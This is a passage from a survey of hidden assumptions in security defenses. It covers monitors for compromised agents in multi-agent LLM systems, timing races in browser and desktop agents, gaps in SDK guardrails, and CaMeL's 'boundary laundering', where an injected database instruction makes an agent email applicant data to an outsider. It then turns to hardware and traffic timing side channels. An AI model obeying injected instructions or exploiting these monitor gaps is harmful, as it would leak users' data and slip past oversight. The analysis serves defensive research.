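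The cause of the fall is less certain. Task queues make messages stale, but they also change which agents act, how often and on what. Xu and colleagues do not say at what points they ran the graph-based detectors in the runs without rounds, or whether they retrained them. If they didn't, the detectors may have done badly because the data was unfamiliar. Miao and colleagues found a loss of similar size with rounds in place, where G-Safeguard's AUC on memory attacks was about 95% when its training included such attacks and 61% when it had trained only on prompt injection. Both groups were also promoting their own detectors, so neither had much reason to get the best performance from G-Safeguard. Xu and colleagues do not report attack success separately for runs with and without rounds, so it is unclear how many more attacks would succeed without them.

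### What AcMAS assumes

AcMAS checks each agent separately instead of using the graph, so the agents don't have to act in sync. It reads an agent's *activations*, the numbers its language model computes while writing a reply, and compares them with an average from normal runs. If they differ by more than a set amount, AcMAS flags the agent and pushes the activations back toward the average while the agent rewrites its reply. Correcting agents also disrupts the work less than isolating them. Under attack, systems with AcMAS completed 98% of their tasks, and systems with G-Safeguard completed 83%.

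The detector needs other conditions instead:

- The operator must have access to the activations. That excludes agents that run on a commercial model through its provider's interface.
- The normal runs must come from a similar task. When Xu and colleagues took them from CSQA and tested on InjecAgent, AcMAS flagged every healthy agent and its F1 was 0.49. Adding 300 normal runs from the new task to the 100 old ones raised it to 0.92. The researchers say that 50 to 100 runs are enough if the operator discards the old average and starts again.
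- The attacker must not shift an agent's activations gradually. Xu and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, but leave it as an open problem.

It is hard to explain why AcMAS scored an F1 as high as 0.93 on HotPotQA with task queues, where it never updates its average. When agents run in rounds, AcMAS keeps updating the average as they run, and turning this off lowered its F1 on the same data from 0.95 to 0.87.

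Users of a graph-based detector could also restore rounds by holding all messages until every agent has replied and then running the check. As with consensus protocols, one agent that never replies could then stall the system, and a deadline to prevent this would bring back the out-of-date messages. Users could instead give the detector the age of each message and train it on runs with task queues. Xu and colleagues do not report testing either approach.

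Newer detectors still use rounds. *INFA-Guard* (2026) models a system as a series of iterations in which agents act in a set order. Most tests in *SAIGuard* (2026) used eight agents, with an initial round of replies followed by three rounds of messages.

### Fixed membership, routes and roles

The same tests usually fix the set of agents and the links between them. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, 44 of which were mainly evaluations or benchmarks. The set of agents stayed fixed in 42 of the 44, and the other two allowed a limited number of new agents under a single administrator. Many attack studies also fix the message routes and each agent's role, but deployed systems may create agents, reroute messages and hand over permissions while they run.

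Any guarantee that depends on the proportion of faulty agents can fail if agents can create other agents. Under the rule n > 3f, where n is the total number of agents and f is the number of faulty ones, a system of ten agents can tolerate three faulty ones. If one of the three creates a helper that is also compromised, four of the eleven agents are faulty and the rule no longer holds.

Yang and colleagues propose describing every defense in five parts, which they call a defense contract. Here it is applied to G-Safeguard:

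| Part | Question | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Path target | Which route from attack to harm does it block? | Misleading messages that spread from compromised agents |
| Observation | What can it monitor? | All agents' messages and links, at the end of each round |
| Intervention | What can it change, and when? | It cuts suspicious agents' outgoing links before the next round |
| Trust boundary | What must stay trustworthy or unchanged? | Complete message logs and synchronized rounds |
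| Recovery | What can it repair if prevention fails? | Nothing in agents that have already been misled |

Execution conditions belong under the trust boundary in the table. Yang and colleagues list synchrony and a stable topology among their examples, and warn that changes in membership or routing can invalidate these assumptions during a run. Filling in the table would show that G-Safeguard depends on rounds, but someone would still have to measure how late a message can be before detection suffers.

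Few studies have directly measured how well graph-based detectors work when the topology changes. There is better evidence on topologies that are new to the detector but stay fixed. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on groups of eight agents and tested it on groups of 20 to 80. With 65 agents, it reduced the share misbehaving after three rounds from 51% to 12%. With 50 agents, BlindGuard reduced that share from 21% to 4%. Wang and colleagues write that they "can reasonably posit" that G-Safeguard would also handle constantly changing topologies, but the only links that changed during their runs were those the detector cut.

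Some defenses deliberately change the network. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a trust score for each agent, which rises slowly with good behavior and falls sharply after a violation. If the score drops too low, the system replaces the agent with a new copy that has the same role and links but none of the old memory. The paper compares this method with another defense, AgentShield, but not with graph-based detectors. A detector such as G-Safeguard would have no earlier messages from the new copy to analyze.

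A defense can also state its topology condition as part of its guarantee. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, each agent scores its neighbors' answers and discards up to F of those that score lower than its own. The guarantee covers a fixed network that is "(F + 1)-robust", which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbors outside that group. In such a network, the filter cannot leave an agent without messages or split the network into isolated parts. Designers can check the condition before deployment and again whenever a link changes.

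Removing one incoming link from every agent can lower a network's robustness by one. The experiments used F = 3 and a robustness of 4, the minimum the filter's guarantee requires. If a detector added to that network wrongly cut off a healthy agent, as in the spare-parts example, that guarantee could fail.

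## Safety checks on AI agents when the world changes before the action

Out-of-date messages can make a detector flag the wrong agent. Out-of-date information can also mislead a single agent when it checks something, such as a ticket price, and acts on the result several seconds later. If the price rises in between, the agent can exceed a spending limit despite having checked it. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) race, and they knew about it in file systems long before AI agents existed.

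### A race over a file name

Suppose a program on a shared Unix computer has administrator rights and saves text for ordinary users. To keep users from overwriting files that belong to others, it works in two steps:

1. It checks that the user may write to the file /tmp/notes.
2. It opens /tmp/notes and writes the text.

Between the check and the opening of the file, the user can replace the file with a link of the same name that points to the system's password file. The program then follows the link and overwrites the passwords. The check is correct when it runs, but the guarantee also depends on the name still pointing to the same file afterward, and the program doesn't enforce that.

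Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe the usual repairs. A program can open the file first, then check and write to the opened file, which remains the same file even if someone reassigns the name. Or it can use an *atomic* operation, a single system call that checks and acts without letting anything change in between.

### The same race on a web page

An agent that uses a browser captures the page, sends it to a language model and carries out the action the model chooses. The model often needs 5 to 15 seconds for this, and the page keeps running in the meantime. Jiang and colleagues count a change as a vulnerability if

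s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the state of the page when the agent captures it, s_u is the state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. So a change to the page counts only if it gives the same action a different target. A new advertisement at the bottom of the page would not normally count.

Suppose an agent is told to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500, so the agent decides to buy. While it is deciding, the price refreshes to $700, and its click buys a ticket the user had ruled out. This can happen without an attack. On the Forbes homepage, the researchers saw an advertisement load late and cover the spot where an agent was about to click.

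### How agents did in tests

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for races between an agent's successive tool calls. They labeled by hand 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging services. In 56 of the tasks, one call read something and a later call relied on it not having changed.

They then tried three repairs on an agent running GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number from 55 to 53. A monitor that watched for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans. Fusing two tools into one call worked better, cutting the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. But the model then no longer reads the result of the check before the action, so fusing only suits decisions that a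 simple rule can make.

Lilienthal and Hong report that the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8% with all three repairs in place. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which marked 55 of 66 plans as vulnerable. It probably counts only the runs that the monitor flagged, since a monitor that catches 14% of the 55 vulnerable plans would catch about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, the improvement amounts to three fewer alarms from a monitor that misses most vulnerable plans. The study also measured only exposure, because nobody tried to exploit the gaps.

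Jiang and colleagues did change pages while agents were working. They tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five live websites:

| What changes before the action | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers the intended link | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A price rises above the user's limit | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires | 2 | 10 of 10 |

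The three agents that withstood layout changes select a page element by its identity. The other seven click at screen coordinates, so they click whatever is there at that moment. Selecting by identity does not help when a price changes, because the agent still finds the correct button and clicks it.

These results show that the agents fail to notice changes, but not how often pages change at a bad moment. The purpose-built pages changed on fixed schedules. In one of the live cases, the agent had to report Apple's current share price, and an outdated quote counted as a failure, which an agent that takes seconds to answer can hardly avoid. The expired passwords mainly meant that the user had to try again, though an agent that is always too slow might never log in.

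### Checking again just before the action

Jiang and colleagues tried two repairs on one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's prompt made no measurable difference. Even with the warning, the model's decisions were still based on an old copy of the page.

The other repair, validation, checks just before each action whether the page has changed while the model was deciding. Two standard browser functions record changes to the page's content and to the size of its elements during that time. If they have recorded no changes, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels it and alerts the user. With validation, none of the 14 cases produced a failure in any run, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

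The defense earned that perfect score partly because its rule is strict. The software cancels the action after any change it records, and every test case involved a change. A canceled purchase counts as a success for the defense even though the user has no ticket. The researchers acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also stop the agent, but they do not report how often. On a page with live prices, the agent might rarely be able to act.

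*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that manage computer infrastructure. In its example, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is about to use it. An audit note then changes the snapshot's version number. A check that compares version numbers would block the agent, although the snapshot is still fine. A check on the facts that matter, here whether the snapshot is still eligible, lets the agent proceed after an audit note and stops it after a failed validation. For the ticket buyer, the equivalent is to check whether the price is still at most $600, rather than whether anything on the page has changed.

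### What the second check takes for granted

Validation has hidden assumptions of its own. One is that nothing changes between the second check and the action, a gap that Jiang and colleagues measured at about 0.13 seconds. An attacker who controls the page has to time a change to land in that gap, without knowing exactly how long the model will take. If planning time is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 15 seconds, the best chance of hitting the gap is

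0.13 / (15 − 10) = 0.026

or 2.6%. In practice the attacker did worse. A change timed at 13 seconds succeeded twice in 1,000 trials, and one at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded three times.

The researchers conclude that exploiting the gap is impractical, which seems right for a single visit by a single agent. But with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who gets 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a popular page could receive that many visits from agents.

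Validation also works only if the monitor can detect whatever changes. A ticket price may go up on the airline's server before the page displays it. On a desktop computer, other programs can alter the screen without changing the web page.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, studied the desktop case. Over ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the time from screenshot to action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. The attacker already has an ordinary program running in the user's session, so it is stronger than the owner of a web page. The defense takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the old one, both around the click and across the whole screen. It also looks for suspicious new windows.

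| What changes before the click | Trials | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| A new window or dialog appears on the screen | 135 | 135 |
| A hidden window comes to the front, over the button | 45 | 45 |
| The web page redirects the click but looks the same | 45 | 1 |

Even the one attack caught in the last row was caught by luck, because an unrelated browser animation set off the alarm. Comparing screenshots protects the user only if a dangerous change alters the picture. The score for new windows is also less impressive than it looks, because in 90 of those 135 trials the attacker used a small banner or a dialog box, neither of which redirected any clicks when Xu tested them without the defense. There were no false alarms in 30 runs without an attacker, but that is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

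Xu points out that a monitor inside the web page cannot detect the desktop windows that appear in screenshots. Using both the monitor and screenshots would cover more changes. Xu suggests adding a check of the page's underlying code but has not tested one.

Neither defense combines the check and the action into one uninterruptible step. To do that, Jiang and colleagues propose functions that current browsers lack, which would briefly freeze part of a page or carry out a click only if a stated condition still holds. Where the agent deals directly with a seller's server, the order could include a maximum price, and the server could reject the order if the actual price is higher.

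### Approvals that expire

Some developers have a second language model approve each action before it happens. This check adds another delay, during which a correct approval can go out of date. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often this happens in simulations of five self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network and a marketplace that repairs its own software. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of actions that were acceptable when approved were no longer acceptable eight simulator steps later, even with no attacker involved. If each step lasted a quarter of a second, eight steps would match a check that takes two seconds.

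Their repair gives each approval an expiry time:

steps until expiry = distance from the limit / recent average change per step

Suppose a network must keep packet loss at or below 10%. Loss is currently 4% and has lately been changing by about one percentage point per step, so the approval lasts six steps. If the action would take place after eight steps, the system uses a fallback instead. This rule reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%.

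The expiry rule assumes that the near future will be about as volatile as the recent past, so a sudden jump can still invalidate an approval. It also needs a safe fallback, and doing nothing is not always safe. A fixed deadline for all approvals would be simpler but can perform worse. In the sensor network, average reward stayed at −960 with the expiry rule and fell to −1,200 with a fixed deadline.

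Shraga and colleagues had an exact checker issue the approvals in this experiment to separate the effect of outdated approvals from that of bad judgment, so the results do not show how well the rule would work with a language model's approvals. A faster guardrail would not always help, because in two of the five systems an action's status changed almost as often after one step as after eight.

Some systems run a safety check once and rely on the result indefinitely. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of coding agents, lists this pattern as "checked once, trusted forever". For example, a system may verify an add-on package's signature at installation and then rely on that check every time the agent uses the package.

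### Guardrails that run beside the agent

A check can also finish too late. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, lets developers attach *guardrails*, functions that inspect an agent's input or output and can halt the run. According to *Guardrails*, OpenAI's guide to the JavaScript version, input guardrails start at the same time as the agent by default. The agent may therefore have already used its tools by the time a guardrail halts the run.

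For a hypothetical malicious request, the guardrail takes 1.5 seconds, the agent's model takes 1.0 second to decide to send an email, and sending it takes 0.2 seconds.

| Time (seconds) | Parallel guardrail (default) | Blocking guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Guardrail and agent start | Guardrail starts |
| 1.0 | Agent calls the email tool | Guardrail still running |
| 1.2 | Email goes out | Guardrail still running |
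| 1.5 | Guardrail halts the run | Guardrail halts the run before the agent starts |

The reason for the default is speed. With a harmless request, the parallel version finishes after 1.5 seconds and the blocking version after 2.7.

A parallel guardrail prevents unwanted actions only if it finishes before the agent's first tool call. The guardrail in the example would have stopped the email if it had needed only half a second. A developer who tests on an idle server might therefore see the guardrail stop every malicious request in time, then lose that protection when heavy traffic slows it.

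OpenAI's guide discloses the risk, but a developer who keeps the default never has to touch the setting. To make the agent wait for a guardrail, the developer sets runInParallel to false, or run_in_parallel to False in Python. A newer OpenAI guide, *Guardrails and human review*, recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel guardrails when a quick response matters more. If an agent only answers questions and nobody sees the answer before the guardrail finishes, a parallel guardrail wastes some computation at worst.

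### Agents that the guardrails skip

In a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Suppose a reception agent hands a customer's complaint to a billing agent, which issues a refund and then hands over to a third agent to write the reply. The billing agent's input and output guardrails would never run, even though it is the agent that spends money. Developers could easily miss this because the SDK has them configure guardrails separately on each agent.

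OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect. Tool guardrails do this and run on every call to the tool, but they only work on tools that the developer has written as functions. The exceptions listed in the JavaScript guide include the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files, which can do a lot of damage.

A developer can also require a person's approval before a tool runs, even when the tool belongs to an agent deep in the chain. The SDK can save the paused run and resume it once the person answers. This brings back the original race, and the gap between proposal and action may last hours. An order that was still in the warehouse when the agent proposed to cancel it may have shipped by the time someone approves the cancellation, so the tool should check the order again before it acts.

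### CaMeL when one agent calls another

Even a defense that protects every agent in a system may not protect the system. Emails, web pages and other material that an agent reads can contain instructions from an attacker, a technique known as *indirect prompt injection*. CaMeL, a defense from 2025, blocks it by keeping such material away from the model that plans the agent's actions:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the data that the tools return. It writes a short program that lays out which tools to call and when.
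2. A second model, which cannot use tools, handles untrusted text, for example by summarizing it.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

An attacker's text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new action. This guarantee, called control-flow integrity, assumes that the request the planning model reads comes from someone trustworthy.

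Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show that this assumption fails when one agent calls another as a tool, because the second agent treats the first one's message as its user's request. They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

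The database agent and the coordinating agent ran the same programs as they did without the planted text. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the planted instruction as part of the request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider. The researchers call this *boundary laundering* because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

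They also prove that the problem is general. Their proof covers systems in which each agent except the top one has a single parent that calls it. It assumes that agents are flexible enough for some request to make an agent call one tool and use the result in a call to another. Take any agent with a tool that returns untrusted data:

- If this agent can call another agent, some request will make it put the untrusted data into its message to that agent.
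- If it cannot, it has a parent. Some request will make the parent call it, receive the untrusted data and call it again with a message based on that data.

Either way, a planning model reads untrusted text as its instructions. The proof shows that such requests exist, but not that they are common.

To see how much this matters, the researchers split the tools in AgentDojo's tasks among several agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. Multi-CaMeL is their fix for the problem.

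| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Protecting each agent separately removed nearly all the successful attacks. About nine of 4,745 still got through, all by boundary laundering. This result may overstate the defense's effectiveness, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents. Instructions written to pass from one agent to the next might succeed more often.

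Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and data from tools. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, while the data travels separately as named variables whose contents the model cannot read. The interpreter enforces the split by rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 points and a further 0.85.

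Peters-Gill and colleagues prove the new guarantee only for the same single-parent systems, not for agents that share memory or exchange messages through queues, as many of those in the previous section do. The guarantee also holds only if the interpreter recognizes every value that depends on untrusted data. CaMeL's interpreter sometimes misses one, such as a variable that the program left unchanged because of untrusted data. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter and has the same flaw.

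## Cryptography when running time depends on secrets

An interpreter like CaMeL's tracks data as a program passes it around. But a program can leak a secret without passing it anywhere, because its running time may depend on the secret. Engineers call such an unintended source of information a *side channel*. Cryptographers have had to deal with timing attacks since 1996, and these attacks can also expose records in private databases.

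A security proof for a cipher normally assumes that an attacker sees only the messages that go in and come out. Under that assumption, working out the key may be practically impossible. The proof does not cover an attacker who also measures how long the computer takes.

### Guessing a password with a stopwatch

Suppose a server stores a password of eight lowercase letters. It compares each guess with the password one letter at a time and rejects the guess at the first wrong letter. There are 26^8, or about 209 billion, possible passwords, so an attacker who learns only whether each guess is right may have to try them all.

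However, the server takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is correct, because it goes on to compare the second. By timing the rejections, the attacker can find the letters one after another, with at most 26 guesses for each:

26 × 8 = 208 guesses

Even if noisy timings force the attacker to repeat every guess 1,000 times, the total is 208,000, about a millionth of 209 billion.

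Ciphers can leak in the same way. A simple program for RSA, a common encryption method, does an extra multiplication for every 1 in the binary form of the key, so its running time depends on the key even though the mathematics of RSA is unaffected.

### Constant-time programming

The server can avoid the leak by comparing all eight letters every time and answering only at the end. *Constant-time programming* extends this idea to whole programs with three rules:

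- Secrets must not decide which instructions run, so there can be no "if" or loop that depends on one.
- Secrets must not decide which memory address the program reads or writes. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so the speed of a later access can show which addresses the program used.
- The program may only use instructions that take the same time for all values.

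For example, a program may need to swap two numbers, a and b, if a secret bit s is 1. Instead of an "if", it can compute

d = s × (a − b)
new a = a − d
new b = b + d

If s is 0, d is 0 and nothing changes. If s is 1, the numbers trade places. The processor runs the same instructions in both cases. (Real libraries use an equivalent trick with individual bits.)

Programmers who follow these rules perfectly still depend on the processor to run the same instructions in the same time, whatever the data. Many cryptographers took this for granted. De Feo, El Mrabet and colleagues (2022) wrote in *SIKE Channels* that timing analysis is "easily countered with constant-time code". But some of the features that chip designers add for speed behave differently depending on the data.

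### Hertzbleed

Constant-time code fixes the number of clock cycles that a computation needs. How long it takes also depends on the processor's frequency:

time = number of cycles / frequency

Modern processors run fast until they reach a limit on power or heat, then slow down just enough to stay within it. A processor's power use depends partly on the data it processes, including how many of the bits are 1. In *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022) ran one instruction repeatedly on an Intel processor, changing only the data. The frequency alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 gigahertz, and the more 1s the data contained, the more time the processor spent at 4.3.

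They then attacked SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys designed to withstand quantum computers. They tested the constant-time versions in Cloudflare's CIRCL library and Microsoft's PQCrypto-SIDH. Certain malformed messages make SIKE's calculation produce a long series of zeros, but only if a particular bit of the secret key differs from the bit before it. Zeros take less power to process, so the server runs faster and replies sooner.

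With CIRCL, a batch of 300 simultaneous requests took at most 660.2 milliseconds if the calculation collapsed and at least 662.5 if it did not. The researchers timed 400 batches for each bit and recovered the whole 378-bit key in 36 hours. The attack on PQCrypto-SIDH needed batches of 1,000 requests and took 89 hours.

SIKE's check for malformed messages would have rejected every one of these, but it came at the end of the calculation, after the zeros had affected the server's speed. Cloudflare and Microsoft fixed their libraries by adding another check at the start, which made this part of the protocol 5% slower in CIRCL and 11% slower in PQCrypto-SIDH.

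That repair protects only SIKE. According to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, Intel and AMD had no plans to fix the problem in their processors' microcode, and Intel published guidance for software developers instead. Users can switch off the feature that raises the frequency above its base level, but this may not stop the leak on some systems. It would also hold one tested processor at 3.0 GHz, compared with about 4 GHz under a heavy load.

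SIKE also has a mathematical flaw. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* describes an attack that needs no timing measurements and breaks SIKE's weakest proposed settings in about an hour on a single processor core. The frequency leak is unrelated to that flaw. In 2023 the Hertzbleed researchers reported that the leak also affects constant-time versions of ECDSA, a widely used signature method, and of Classic McEliece, an encryption method.

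The researchers could not reproduce the attack on two older Intel processors, which stay at their base frequency when more than one core is busy. An engineer could therefore test a library on one of these machines, find no leak, and lose the protection by moving the same code to a newer machine.

### GoFetch

Fetching data from main memory is slow, so processors have a prefetcher, which predicts what a program will need next and loads it into the cache early. An ordinary prefetcher bases its predictions on the addresses the program has already used, which in constant-time code do not depend on secrets. Apple's M-series chips have a prefetcher that also uses the data itself. If a value resembles a memory address, the prefetcher loads whatever is stored at that address. It can therefore use a secret value as an address even though the program never does.

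An earlier study, Augury, discovered this prefetcher but concluded that it reacts only when a program works through a list of addresses, which cryptographic code rarely does. *GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that reading a single value can be enough to trigger it. In the swap example, suppose that b resembles an address and a does not. After the swap, a's original location holds an address-like value only if s is 1. When the program next reads that location, the prefetcher may load data into the cache, which another program on the same machine can detect.

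Using this effect, they extracted keys from four constant-time programs on an Apple M1:

| Code tested | Time on the victim's machine | Further computation afterward |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 decryption (Go) | 49 minutes | Almost none |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange (OpenSSL) | 2.3 hours | Almost none |
| Kyber-512 key exchange | 59 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Dilithium-2 signatures (CIRCL) | 9.9 hours | 4.6 hours |

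Apple was still investigating when the paper came out, more than three months after the researchers reported the problem. The team behind Go's cryptography rated it as low severity. The designers of Kyber and Dilithium agreed that users could run the code on the M1's slower "efficiency" cores, which lack the prefetcher, but said the long-term solution was new hardware.

OpenSSL's developers replied that attacks from the same machine fall outside their threat model, the list of attacks they aim to resist. So they know about the assumption, but it is hidden from anyone who installs an application without knowing that it uses OpenSSL.

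Chen and colleagues did not measure how much the repairs would slow programs down, but they expected a significant slowdown on the efficiency cores. Another option, *blinding*, mixes secret values with random numbers before the program uses them, but it requires changes to each program and can be slow. The M3 has a setting that turns the prefetcher off. According to the project's website, also titled *GoFetch*, a developer found such a setting for the M1 and M2 in April 2024, but macOS did not support it at the time.

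### Whisper Leak

Chatbots usually send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it. Each piece contains one or more tokens, which are words or parts of words. The standard encryption for web traffic, TLS, hides the text but not its length:

size of encrypted piece = size of text + a constant

If the constant is 20 bytes and each word travels separately, "laundering is illegal" produces pieces of 30, 22 and 27 bytes. An eavesdropper can subtract 20 from each and learn that the words have 10, 2 and 7 letters. The time between pieces also depends on what the model is writing.

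In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to infer the topic of a conversation from these sizes and gaps. They collected encrypted replies from 28 commercial models. They asked each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, and 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

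They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing here. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

Almost half the questions in this data were about money laundering. In real traffic such questions are rare, so most alarms could be false even if the classifier seldom makes a mistake. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a mixture with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For 17 models, they calculated that an eavesdropper could catch 20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms (100% precision).

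The test was too small to establish this. When the eavesdropper tries to catch 50% of relevant conversations, precision for four of the models falls from 100% to 10.5%. One false alarm among 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the 11,716, would produce exactly that result:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,343) = 0.105

So 100% probably means no false alarms in about 2,300 conversations. That is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.13%, or 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations. Precision could then be as low as 0.2 / (0.2 + 13), or 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the figures are extrapolations and advise reading them conservatively.

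### Hiding the size and timing of replies

By the time Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) was published, OpenAI and Microsoft had begun adding random amounts of meaningless text to each piece of a reply. The paper reports that Mistral had introduced something similar and that xAI had also deployed a protection. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, the added text lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time had a similar effect on OpenAI's version, as did inserting fake packets, which doubled or tripled the traffic. GPT-4o mini was hard to protect, but for most other models tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk.

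Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on its own service. This is plausible despite the score of 92.9%, because even a small increase in false alarms makes a rare topic much harder to find. But padding doesn't hide timing, and the classifiers kept improving with more training data.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and grouping have defeated an older attack that reconstructed the text of replies from token lengths, and argues that topic classifiers depend on having seen similar prompts in training. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified a prompt's category, out of six, with 76.7% accuracy (guessing would give 16.7%), and the model that answered, out of ten, with 97.7% accuracy. But they ran the models on their own server, used only 60 different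 prompts, and assumed that every conversation belonged to a known category.

Hiding everything takes a lot of resources. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) studied traffic from AI agents and found that padding messages to a few standard sizes used 50% more bandwidth but left a classifier's score at 0.99. Only a constant stream of packets combined with fresh identifiers reduced the score to chance.

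Like the processors above, language-model services use shortcuts that save more time on some inputs than on others. In *speculative decoding*, a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, so predictable text arrives in larger pieces. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that an observer could use this pattern to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, with 78% to 100% accuracy depending on the speculative decoding method.

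Many services also save their work on earlier prompts, so a reply starts sooner if another customer recently sent the same text. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defense that hides this difference by delaying the whole reply. Delaying only the first token would not work, because the model keeps writing during the delay and the next tokens are ready too early. The delay has to allow for unusually slow replies, since a shorter one based on the average leaves timing differences that an attacker can exploit.

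### What each attack requires

Many timing attacks need a quiet machine, a huge number of measurements or the attacker's own code on the same processor. The three attacks differ in how far they avoid these requirements:

| Attack | Attacker's position | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Hertzbleed | Any computer that can send the server requests | About 44 million requests for CIRCL, 146 million for PQCrypto-SIDH |
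| GoFetch | An ordinary program on the victim's machine | 32 timings per guess in most of the attacks |
| Whisper Leak | Anywhere that encrypted traffic passes, such as a Wi-Fi network or internet provider | One conversation, after training on about 20,000 |

An attacker can use Hertzbleed without running code on the victim's machine, but needs many measurements. They would have to send the CIRCL server more than 300 requests per second for a day and a half, which a limit on requests would prevent. It is also unclear how well the attack would work on a busy server. The researchers tested it with two computers on the same network and describe no other users whose requests might have changed the processor's power use.

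GoFetch needs fewer measurements and tolerates some background noise by repeating them. But the attacker must already be running a program on the same machine, and the victim's program must keep using the same key on inputs from the attacker. The threat is serious where strangers share a computer, but smaller on a personal laptop, where a malicious program can often do damage in easier ways. The attack on Dilithium also needed four billion signatures beforehand, which would take a server producing 10,000 per second more than four days.

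Whisper Leak largely avoids all three requirements, since the eavesdropper only has to record traffic and can collect the training data from an ordinary account. Its main limit is the rarity of the topic, which matters less if the eavesdropper can watch the same people for longer. Suppose that one person in 10,001 asks about money laundering, that everyone has two conversations, and that this person asks about it both times. With the pessimistic false-alarm rate of 0.13%, an eavesdropper who acts only when both conversations trigger an alarm has a precision of

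0.2² / (0.2² + 10,000 × 0.0013²) = 0.70

or 70%, compared with 1.5% for a single alarm. The eavesdropper would catch only 4% of the people who ask, and the calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. In practice, someone whose innocent questions resemble the topic might trigger them repeatedly.

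## Differential privacy when the program differs from the proof

Hospitals, companies and census offices often want to publish facts about their data without exposing anyone in it. Even when names are removed, outsiders can identify people by matching the remaining details with other data. *Differential privacy* adds random noise and puts a mathematical limit on how much the result can reveal about any one person. The proofs of this limit make assumptions about how a computer generates the noise, what an attacker can observe, and, when the result is a trained model, how the software picks the training data.

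### What ε limits

Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A randomized program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

So one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ, such as one in a million. A smaller ε means more privacy. If δ is zero, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that someone is in the database can become at most

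e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

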